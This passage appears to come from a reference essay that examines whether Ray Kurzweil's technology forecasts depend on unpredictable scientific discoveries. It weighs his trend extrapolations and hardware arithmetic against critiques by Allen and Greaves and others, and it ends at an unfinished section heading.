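# Do Ray Kurzweil's technology forecasts depend on scientific breakthroughs?

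## The forecasts and what counts as a breakthrough

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American computer scientist, inventor and writer who has spent decades predicting when future technologies will arrive. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029, robots the size of blood cells to work inside the body and brain in the 2030s, medical progress to start outpacing ageing around 2032, and people to merge with their machines by 2045. Critics object that several of these technologies depend on basic discoveries, whose timing nobody can predict. Others argue from the history of invention that working devices usually come before the theory that explains them. If so, the missing science may not delay these technologies.

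Kurzweil was already an inventor when he began forecasting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) credits him with text-to-speech synthesis in 1976 and a music synthesizer in 1983. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, he said that he had begun tracking computation to time his product launches, and that by 1983 he had noticed its exponential growth. (The LifeArchitect website has a machine-made transcript of the talk on its page *Ray Kurzweil*.) He later worked at Google. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) describes him as a futurist and researcher who advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company.

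### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's longest-standing forecast concerns the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine can think. Human judges exchange typed messages with an unseen machine and unseen people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell it from the people.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) keeps 2029 as his date for a machine to pass the Turing test, a forecast he traces to his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Turing left open how to run the test. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil calls much more difficult than other versions.

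His prediction for 2029 has become more ambitious, though. In Barcelona he spoke of "artificial general intelligence", and in an October 2024 interview he explained that he means a machine at least as good as any human at anything a human can do. He connects this to his Turing test prediction by arguing that a machine able to pass would have to hide its abilities, since solving every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human. The two standards are still different, because a program might fool judges in a typed chat but be useless at most jobs, or do most jobs superbly but fail the chat.

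For the 2030s, Kurzweil forecasts nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream. In his 2024 book, he predicts that during that decade people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By the late 2030s, he expects, "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". In the October 2024 interview, he said that nanorobots would reach much further into the brain than the current implants from Neuralink and Synchron. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the book in The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean explains that billions of nanobots would enter through the blood and place electrodes in the brain, and might even replace the blood supply. Kean points out that no one has yet invented a way to insert the electrodes without surgery.

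Kurzweil's forecast for longevity escape velocity moved from 2029 to around 2032 between March 2024 and March 2025. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that a person ends the year no nearer to death from ageing than they began it. In March 2024, Kurzweil told the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that humanity would get there by 2029, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026). Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reported that his new book gave 2030. In Barcelona in March 2025 he said "around 2032", and he has kept to that date since. MIT News reported 2032 from a later talk, as did The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* in June 2026 and Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* in July.

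Kurzweil puts the present rate at up to four months regained for each year lived, so medicine would have to triple that gain between 2025 and 2032. He does not promise immortality, since accidents would still kill people. He also limits the claim to people who are diligent about health care and nutrition, which makes it hard to check. National life expectancy figures cover everybody, so they could stay flat in 2032 while he claimed success for the few people who were diligent.

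The last forecast is the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for the period when machine intelligence transforms human life in ways we can't now foresee. In the 2005 book he put it at around 2045, and in Barcelona he called that date conservative. He says people will by then have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument, concludes that the date comes largely from extrapolating trends in computer hardware and guessing how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

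Some of these forecasts depend on others. In the October 2024 interview, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked why the Singularity should take until 2045 if machines match us by 2029. Kurzweil answered that the Singularity is about people merging with AI, and that this requires the nanorobots he expects in the 2030s. If so, the 2045 forecast could fail for lack of nanorobots even if AI arrives on time. The medical forecast also depends on AI, because Kurzweil expects computers to do most of the searching for treatments.

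### Four things a technology may lack

Kurzweil thinks some discoveries are necessary. In the 2005 book, as AI Impacts quotes it, he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and says that understanding the "software of intelligence" matters even more. He expected researchers to gain that understanding by reverse-engineering the brain. He and his critics disagree about whether they will gain it on time.

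The objection that a technology "needs fundamental knowledge" is vague. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites the physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamental new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Someone else raising the objection might mean that neuroscientists do not know how the cortex works, and a programmer might mean only that nobody has found the right algorithm. People call all of these gaps missing breakthroughs, but they affect a forecast's date differently.

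The following sorting belongs to this reference, and neither Kurzweil nor his critics use it. A technology that does not exist yet may lack any of four things:

- A new law, meaning a discovery about how nature works in general. Electricity from a nuclear power station depended on one. Until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938, no budget would have bought a working reactor, because nobody knew that the uranium nucleus could split.
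- System knowledge, meaning knowledge of how one particular thing works, without any new law of nature. Doctors had antibiotics for decades while they blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium, and a short course of pills now cures them.
- A design idea, meaning a new method or arrangement of known parts that makes something work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Travellers had both wheels and suitcases for a very long time before the luggage executive Bernard Sadow patented his rolling suitcase in 1972.
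- Only more of known means: money, labour, data or computing power, applied by methods already in hand. A city that wants another metro line is in this position.

Some cases don't fit the scheme neatly. Deutsch's new epistemology is perhaps closest to a very large design idea, since it would be neither a law of physics nor a fact about one system. A technology can also lack several of these at once, or lack different things depending on how its builders approach it. Someone who tries to build human-level AI by copying the brain needs far more knowledge of the brain than someone who tries to build it with an algorithm that isn't based on the brain.

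### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues make a simpler distinction between achievements that need grind and achievements that need insight. They use "grind" to mean applying hard work and resources to a problem, with confidence that these will solve it. A problem needs insight when hard work won't solve it and somebody has to have a new, unexpected idea.

Their extreme case of grind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They attribute its regularity to averaging, because the separate efforts of a great many engineers in many fields add up to a fairly predictable exponential. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 (the paper prints 1885, apparently a slip). Mathematicians have worked on it ever since without proving it, and it is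 hard to see how anyone could predict the year of a proof. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if building a true AI is a problem of that kind, forecasts of its date should have much wider error bars.

They say in a footnote that the distinction is one of degree. They also say that assuming grind does not make a forecast accurate, because the forecaster first has to show that grind is enough. In 2014 they thought that few predictions had made that case convincingly. Their example of success was whole brain emulation, the plan to run a mind on a computer by scanning a brain in detail and simulating the scan. Most people who forecast AI from Moore's law simply assume that once computers are powerful enough, someone will be able to write the program. Their forecasts therefore depend on arithmetic and on an expert's opinion that a given level of computing power will lead to AI.

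Of the four kinds of problem, those that need only known means can be solved by routine work, while those that need a new scientific law depend on insight about as much as any problem can. Problems that need knowledge of a system or a design idea fall somewhere in between. Biologists can sequence genomes on a schedule, and an engineer can find a good design by trying ten thousand bad ones, but routine work had not led doctors to suspect that a bacterium caused ulcers. Much of the argument about Kurzweil is over these two middle kinds of problem.

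### The linear model

The worry about missing discoveries draws on a familiar view that new technology comes from basic research, which scientists do without thought of practical ends. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American scientific research during World War II, argued for this view in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report he sent to President Truman in July 1945. He wanted the government to keep funding research in peacetime. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" because new products and processes rest on new principles, which he argued come from basic research.

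Later writers turned this into a stricter sequence, now called the linear model, in which basic research comes first, followed by applied research and then technology. Bush did not lay out the steps so rigidly, and he was writing about budgets, not predicting when inventions would arrive. If, as the model implies, every new technology depends on an earlier discovery, then anyone who predicts when a technology will arrive is also implicitly predicting that the discovery will be made by then.

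Bush also thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research will yield useful discoveries, although nobody can accurately predict the result of any one investigation. Both Kurzweil and his critics could use this point. Kurzweil needs the statistical certainty to be strong enough to support a dated forecast. His critics say that a cure for ageing requires particular discoveries, and that a good average rate of discovery does not guarantee that those will be made when needed.

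### The three positions

Kurzweil holds the trend view, that one can predict the date of a capability from a long-run trend without knowing which breakthroughs will produce it. He bases this on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. The discovery-first view is that some of the technologies he forecasts require scientific discoveries whose dates nobody can predict. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this view more specific with their "complexity brake", the idea that the more people learn about a natural system, the harder it gets to understand it further. The technology-first view is that working technology usually precedes its theory, so new technology needs no new fundamental knowledge. Some of the best support for this view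 comes from Eric Drexler's exploratory engineering, which works out what known physical law permits people to build before they have the tools to build it.

The technology-first view only partly defends Kurzweil. A machine may need no new law of nature but still need a design idea that nobody has had, and nobody can schedule that either. Kurzweil could agree with his critics about every missing discovery on their list and still keep his dates, provided that discoveries as a whole arrive at a steady enough rate.

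Several questions would help settle the matter. The first is how often inventors have had to wait for scientists. The second is how Kurzweil's earlier forecasts turned out, and whether he did worse when they required more than cheaper computing. The third is whether engineers needed a theory of the mind to build the AI systems that now converse and write software. The last is what kinds of advances are still needed for nanobots and longer lives.

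Kurzweil is counting on AI to supply what is missing. The News International quotes him as expecting computers to generate millions of possible treatments for every problem and test them all, with trials on "simulated humans" by 2030. Kean replies that a drug still has to be tested in living creatures, however good it looks on a computer, and that this takes time.

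## Kurzweil's case for reading dates off trends

When Talia Goldberg asked Kurzweil in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* what had led him to the dates 2029 and 2045, he pointed to a plot of how much computing power a dollar bought between 1939 and 2023, which he called his main graph. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the amount by the same factor. The points lie roughly along a straight line, which on that scale means exponential growth.

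He thinks other forecasters go wrong because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume that recent progress will simply continue at the same rate. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they were a hundred years away at the current rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubled every decade, so that a century's worth would take only 25 calendar years. (A steady doubling every decade gives about thirty. Kurzweil also assumed that the doubling was speeding up.)

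That example is flawed because nobody has a unit of progress in general. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) still applies his law to all technology and to biological evolution, but he explains that he can chart it precisely for information technologies because they have well-defined measures, such as calculations per second per dollar. In the 2024 book, he states the law in terms of information technologies.

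### Better tools build better tools

Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. Kurzweil puts this feedback into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

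V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially.

Kurzweil then adds spending to his model. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, and he assumes that this spending also grows exponentially. In the revised model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by spending, which produces what he calls double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

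The simpler version assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to Wᵃ, with a set at exactly 1, and its result is sensitive to the value of a. Kurzweil also considers values above 1, for which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but rejects them because matter and energy are finite. He doesn't work through values below 1, where knowledge still helps to produce more knowledge but with diminishing returns. In that case knowledge grows only as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, knowledge does too, even with diminishing returns, but only as long as spending keeps growing.

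Kurzweil considers his assumption cautious because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. If a new circuit doubles a computer's speed and a new processor design doubles it again, the computer runs four times as fast. This argument is reasonable, but algebra can't establish the value of *a*. The equations show which assumptions would produce exponential growth, and the evidence that growth is exponential has to come from the graph.

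### S-curves and successors

No single method of computing improves exponentially forever. Progress follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil compares this to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He accepted that Moore's law would level off too, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide.

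Kurzweil argues that growth continues because engineers switch methods. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation, and found five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms:

- electromechanical machines, like those that tabulated the 1890 US census;
- relays;
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
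- separate transistors;
- integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

Each paradigm follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the next takes over, so a line drawn across the tops of all five keeps rising. By Kurzweil's count, the line also gets steeper, with price-performance doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil adds a similar chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used a different but overlapping set of machines, so the pattern probably doesn't come from Kurzweil's choice of computers.

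Kurzweil expects a successor to be ready each time because inventors, unlike rabbits, don't use up the resources they depend on. Each generation of technology gives them better tools, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new things to try. There is also a commercial reason to expect successors, since alternatives that had seemed too immature become worth paying for once the main method in a large industry stalls.

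None of this guarantees a successor, and Kurzweil doesn't claim that it does. After the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential graphs, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that anyone who extends such a line must "make sure that the paradigms to support this ongoing exponential progression are available". By this standard he has to name plausible successors as well as extend the line, and for computing he named several. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm, and carbon nanotubes were his favourite candidate.

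The sixth paradigm didn't arrive on Kurzweil's schedule. In his 2024 book, he still writes of new technologies replacing transistors in the future. Price-performance kept rising even though he was wrong about the replacement, which helps his general case. But because the replacement hasn't happened, his assumption about successors remains largely untested. Five paradigms give only four changeovers, all in one industry, and the last was more than half a century ago.

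### Smooth totals from unpredictable projects

Kurzweil reads dates off trends because he thinks innovation is more predictable overall than in its individual steps. The pressure of a gas is similarly easy to predict, although nobody can predict the path of one molecule, because pressure results from an enormous number of collisions whose irregularities cancel out. Every point on his curves, Kurzweil writes, represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes add up to smooth trends.

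Kurzweil quotes a less flattering explanation of the smoothness from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who suggested that Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip companies all knew where they needed to be in two years to stay on the curve, and planned their research to get there. Kurzweil replies that the same kind of trend appears where no such plan explains it. The price-performance of magnetic disk drives also improved exponentially, although different engineers at different companies were solving a different problem. His graph of computing also begins decades before anyone made an integrated circuit.

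His favourite example outside computing is the Human Genome Project. When it began in 1990, critics pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because sequencing kept getting cheaper. Reading one base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, cost about ten dollars in 1990 and a couple of cents in 2004. The price was a much better basis for a forecast than the amount of DNA sequenced in the early years, which would have suggested that the critics were right.

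Sequencing the genome illustrates both the method and its limits. The researchers knew exactly what they had to read and already had a way to read it, so they only had to scale up known methods. Averaging helps when many contributions can replace one another. Computers get faster through many improvements, including smaller transistors, better caches and parallel processing, and if one disappoints in a given year, others can make up for it. But when a treatment depends on one particular fact about the body, other advances can't make up for not knowing that fact.

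### Testing the trend against other histories

Armstrong and colleagues devised a test, called a counterfactual resiliency check, for models that extend a pattern without explaining its causes, and they applied it to Kurzweil's model. The check involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. If small accidents would have broken the pattern, anyone who believes in the pattern must either deny that those accidents were possible or admit that the model rests on more assumptions than it seemed to.

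They first applied the check to the broadest version of Kurzweil's law, which he used in 1999 to explain the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing together, and it failed badly. Meteor impacts or nearby gamma-ray bursts could have delayed life on Earth by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Believing that the law fixed the timing of these developments means rejecting a good deal of accepted astronomy, biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none. They concluded that it was "best seen as a literary device".

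The computing trend did much better. It is hard to think of a plausible history in which technological civilisation survived the past fifty years without exponential growth in computing. Removing any one company, inventor or type of component probably wouldn't have stopped it. The check did find one possible hidden assumption, that the trend needs a free market.

This result is useful for Kurzweil, though I would be careful about how much it supports. Armstrong and colleagues describe the method as new and in need of refinement, and they say it is hard to imagine what would have broken the trend partly because nobody agrees on why it works. If people don't know what causes a trend, they won't know which accidents would have ended it. The check also measures how sturdy the trend was in the past, and a sturdy trend can still run into a physical limit.

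### The hardware arithmetic

To turn the trend into a date, one needs to know how much computing power a task requires, how much a given sum buys at the start, and how long that amount takes to double:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required / available)

The number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the required increase. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in the year 2000. Matching the brain for $1,000 would therefore take about eight million times as much computing power, or 23 doublings. At one doubling per year, that would happen in 2023, the date he gave.

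People have criticized the brain estimate, and it may well be wrong. Kurzweil has used several figures. The appendix to the 2005 book gives 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the behaviour of every neuron and connection. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil reported that four methods of estimating the figure for the first kind of simulation all gave results between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶. The table below puts these numbers into the formula, first with the yearly doubling he observed around 2001 and then with the slower sixteen-month doubling he gives in the 2024 book.

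| Calculations per second required | Where the figure comes from | Doublings after 2000 | Date if doubling takes 12 months | Date if doubling takes 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Low end of the range in the reply to Kelly | 15.3 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | Main estimate in the 2005 book | 21.9 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Estimate in the 2001 essay | 22.9 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ | A hundred times the 2001 estimate | 29.6 | 2030 | 2039 |
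| 10¹⁹ | Every neuron and connection | 31.9 | 2032 | 2043 |

If matching the brain takes a hundred times more computing power than Kurzweil thought, computers need about 6.6 more doublings (log₂ 100) to get there. That delays his forecast by less than seven years at his original rate and about nine at the slower one. The best feature of his method is that such a large error moves the date so little.

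Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they apply to every doubling. Kurzweil's 2001 curve implied that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2024 book puts the actual gain at about 11,200 times, roughly a twentieth of what the curve implied. That is 13.5 doublings of about sixteen months each. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time did not keep shortening as the curve had assumed. At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain in roughly 2031, rather than in 2023 as he had forecast.

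The thousand-dollar threshold is arbitrary. A laboratory that can spend a million dollars gets the same computing power ten doublings sooner, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010. The hardware part of his 2029 forecast is therefore robust, and if human-level AI doesn't arrive by then, expensive computing power is unlikely to be the main reason.

The arithmetic behind 2045 is much weaker. As AI Impacts reconstructs it, Kurzweil expected the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. In the early 2030s, that money would buy new computing power at least equal to that of all living human brains combined, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second. He didn't count this as the Singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence deeply enough. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second,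 and each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains today.

AI Impacts asks why the Singularity should wait for a factor of a billion, and Kurzweil's argument contains no good answer. Going from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s requires between twenty and thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five to eight months. At the sixteen-month doubling time he now reports, the same growth would take until between the late 2050s and the early 2070s. His 2045 date required growth in computing to speed up a great deal, and since 2005 it hasn't. He could still defend 2045 by choosing a lower threshold, but then his choice of threshold would determine the date.

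Kurzweil uses the same method for nanobots. In 2001 he wrote that only their size and cost were not yet practical, and since both were trending downward, he expected nanobots by around 2030. At the time he estimated that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, and in 2005 he lowered this to about four. Making a device a hundred times narrower takes 27 years at the first rate and 33 at the second. The calculation is reasonable if size and cost are the only obstacles.

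### The plan for the software

Kurzweil's plan for reverse-engineering the brain begins with better scans. Researchers could already slice a frozen brain and photograph each layer. In 2001, Kurzweil cited a plan by Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Scanners that work from outside the skull were improving too. Kurzweil thought that around 2030, billions of nanobots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every neuron and connection from close up.

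Next, researchers would turn the scans into working models of brain regions. His main example was a model of human hearing, which the engineer Lloyd Watts built from studies of particular types of neuron and their connections. It processed sound along five parallel pathways, ran in real time, and could locate and identify sounds in many of the ways people do. Such models seemed to need about a thousand times less computation than simulating all the neurons they replaced, which explains the gap between his figures of 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁶.

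Kurzweil argued that once researchers had modelled the several hundred regions of the brain, they could extract the principles, including those of the cortex, and run them on much faster machines. In 2006 he estimated that this would take about twenty years. He thought other routes to intelligent software were possible, and offered this one as something like an existence proof that at least one route would be open in time. He thought copying one person's mind would require less theory, because the builders would need to understand how neurons and connections work locally but not necessarily how the whole brain thinks.

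He also argued that the task was manageable. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, and he estimated that compression would reduce this to between 30 and 100 million, because much of it repeats. The genome holds the brain's initial design, so that design must be vastly simpler than the finished brain, with its trillions of connections.

I think this shows less than it seems to, because it limits how long the design can be, and even a short design can be extremely hard to understand. Kurzweil's own book gives an example in its discussion of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. One of them, rule 110, fits on a single line but produces patterns so intricate that in general the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

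The twenty years have now passed. Neuroscientists have not worked out the principles of most brain regions, and AI developers built machines that converse without those principles. Kurzweil can fairly say that he never ruled out other routes. In the 2024 book he praises artificial neural networks because they let people solve problems without understanding them, a very different approach from the plan to reverse-engineer the cortex. He also recalls that in October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. Google presented a system that could do it the following month.

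Still, success by a different route doesn't show that his method can predict dates for software. He supported his original schedule with trends, as he had for hardware. According to AI Impacts, he wrote in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and that models followed closely behind the data. But AI Impacts points out that he never compares the speed of this progress with that of hardware, or measures it in years. The hardware formula works because people can measure both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction in calculations per second. Nobody can say how much understanding of the cortex a builder needs, or what fraction of it neuroscientists have, so the formula has no inputs for this part of the forecast, even before allowing for Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

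## The case that discoveries cannot be scheduled

In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that something like the Singularity might happen one day, but objected to Kurzweil's date of 2045 because it depended on software that nobody knew how to write. They argued that writing it would take scientific discoveries, and that these don't arrive along an exponential curve.

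### Allen and Greaves's premises

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out Allen and Greaves's essay premise by premise. They first argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, since a program that can't hold a conversation won't gain that ability by running a million times faster. Kurzweil did not dispute this.

Allen and Greaves then consider three ways of getting the software. Researchers could learn how the brain thinks and write that down as a program, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or design an intelligent program from scratch. They think all three are unlikely to succeed by 2045.

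In their view, neuroscientists had barely begun to explain human cognition, so Kurzweil's timetable would require brain science to speed up enormously, and they saw no sign of that. They argued that long stretches of laboratory work produce modest results until somebody has an unplanned insight. Their examples include long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use, and neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself. Such an insight can also undo earlier progress. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of reading notes, quotes them as saying that new paradigms make scientists "re-evaluate portions of what they thought they had settled".

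Allen and Greaves also expected understanding to get harder as it advanced, which they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Suppose a neuroscientist discovers that what everyone had treated as one type of cell is really twelve. She has made progress, but she now has twelve types to explain instead of one. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves conceded that this can't go on forever, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical law, but they didn't think the end was near.

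Allen and Greaves used the example of a bird to argue against the idea that a brain could be copied without knowing why it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as writing that a complete anatomical diagram would not be enough to simulate a bird's flight, because the programmer would also have to know "how everything functions together". A brain scan may show which neurons connect to which, but it doesn't by itself show how a given neuron responds to its inputs or how that response changes with experience, and a simulation has to get both roughly right.

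The argument is weakest when applied to designing a program from scratch. Allen and Greaves said that AI research was a long way from human-level intelligence, wasn't improving exponentially, and was also subject to the complexity brake. The last claim doesn't obviously follow, because the brake describes what happens when people study a natural system, which has whatever structure evolution gave it. An engineer who designs a program can choose a simpler structure.

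In places, Allen and Greaves made a stronger claim. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes them as saying that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Taken literally, this means nobody can design AI from scratch without first understanding how people think. The claim would be false if engineers who couldn't explain how people reason built a machine that reasoned as well as people do.

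AI Impacts mainly criticizes the essay for containing no measurements. To conclude that researchers won't reach a goal by 2045, one needs to know how far they have to go and how fast they are progressing, but Allen and Greaves describe both only in words. Other people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them, so AI Impacts treats the question as open. Kurzweil's software forecast also lacks these measurements.

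### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine about a week later. In *Kurzweil Responds*, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen's essay cited only a shorter piece from 2001. Kurzweil said he had written the book to address objections like these, including the claims that software was not progressing and that the brain was too complicated.

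Kurzweil spent part of his reply defending the hardware trend. Allen and Greaves had written that his laws would work until they didn't, and he answered that they were confusing the end of one technology, such as the vacuum tube, with the end of the trend. He may have been right about hardware, but Allen and Greaves could accept every future doubling of computing power and still ask who would write the software.

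Kurzweil answered that software also improves exponentially. He quoted a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that described a production-planning problem. A computer would have needed 82 years to solve it in 1988 but about a minute in 2003, some 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

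The example shows that programmers, like chip designers, can make many small gains that add up to an enormous one. But in 1988 they already had a method that would solve the problem correctly, and only had to make it faster. In 2011 nobody had a program that could reason like a person, even one that took 82 years to do it. If somebody had, human-level AI would have required only more speed, and Kurzweil could have used his hardware formula to predict when it would arrive.

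Kurzweil used his genome argument to rebut the claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. If that were true, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so if the genome comes to 50 million bytes, there are two million connections for every byte. The genome therefore can't specify connections one by one and must contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Kurzweil thought that the cortex held about a billion pattern recognisers, and he pointed out that the cerebellum also repeats the same arrangements of neurons billions of times. He admitted that learning adds a great deal of information after birth, but an AI system can learn too.

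Kurzweil has the better argument on that point, but it does little to weaken Allen and Greaves's case. They were mainly worried about how long scientists would take to understand the brain, and a short recipe can be very hard to understand, as rule 110 shows. Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also warns against judging the complexity of the cerebrum, where most thinking happens, by that of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

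In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, Kurzweil also denies that he wants to simulate a whole brain without knowing what its parts do. So for the reverse-engineering route, he agreed with Allen and Greaves that the science would come before the software, but disagreed about how fast the science would move. He relied on his argument that unpredictable projects average out, which they doubted would hold for neuroscience.

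Kurzweil made a more damaging point when he observed that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does the same things. If AI could keep advancing this way until it reached human level, the complexity brake on neuroscience wouldn't delay it. He didn't press the point, perhaps because he was counting on brain science to speed AI up.

The writer Lincoln Cannon did press this point for the case of copying, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This is partly right. A clerk can photocopy a page in a language she can't read, but only because she knows that the ink matters and the texture of the paper doesn't. Someone copying a brain needs to know which features of neurons matter, and that is still knowledge of the system, although it is much less than a theory of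 thought.

Allen and Greaves's bird example is also a poor argument against designing AI from scratch, because a bird's complexity limits how soon anyone can simulate a bird but is weak evidence about how soon people can fly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes imaginary sceptics who list the differences between birds and flying machines, such as flapping wings and fine anatomical detail, much as AI sceptics list neurotransmitters and glial cells (the brain cells that aren't neurons). Those differences were real, but they didn't stop people from building aeroplanes.

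### Unpredictable and distant are different things

Allen and Greaves combine two objections that lead to different conclusions. If the complexity brake is real, understanding will come late. But if insights are irregular, its timing is unpredictable and it might come early. Their confidence that the Singularity would be "a very long time coming" therefore has to depend on the complexity brake.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the same difficulty in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post about Kurzweil's book. He compared human-level AI with P versus NP, an open problem that asks, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Theorists can state the question exactly and would know what counted as an answer, but they have no idea how to find one. In such cases, Aaronson usually looks for an easier question that somebody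 will have to answer first. He thought researchers were stuck on those easier questions too, both for P versus NP and for AI. When asked to at least estimate the time left, he hedges, because even the greatest mathematicians couldn't say anything very useful about how long it would take to prove results like Fermat's Last Theorem.

If forced "at gunpoint" to guess, Aaronson said, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, with some chance of a surprise along the way. In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of the solution for knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law couldn't predict when AI would arrive, but he argued that a problem looks hopeless to anyone who lacks the key idea, whether that idea is a hundred years away or five. He claimed that heavier-than-air flight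 and atomic energy had still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were only five years off.

Yudkowsky has the better argument. Someone who can't predict when a breakthrough will come should assign some probability to early dates as well as late ones. They have good reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive in 2029, but no reason to be confident that it won't arrive before 2100.

### Popper's argument

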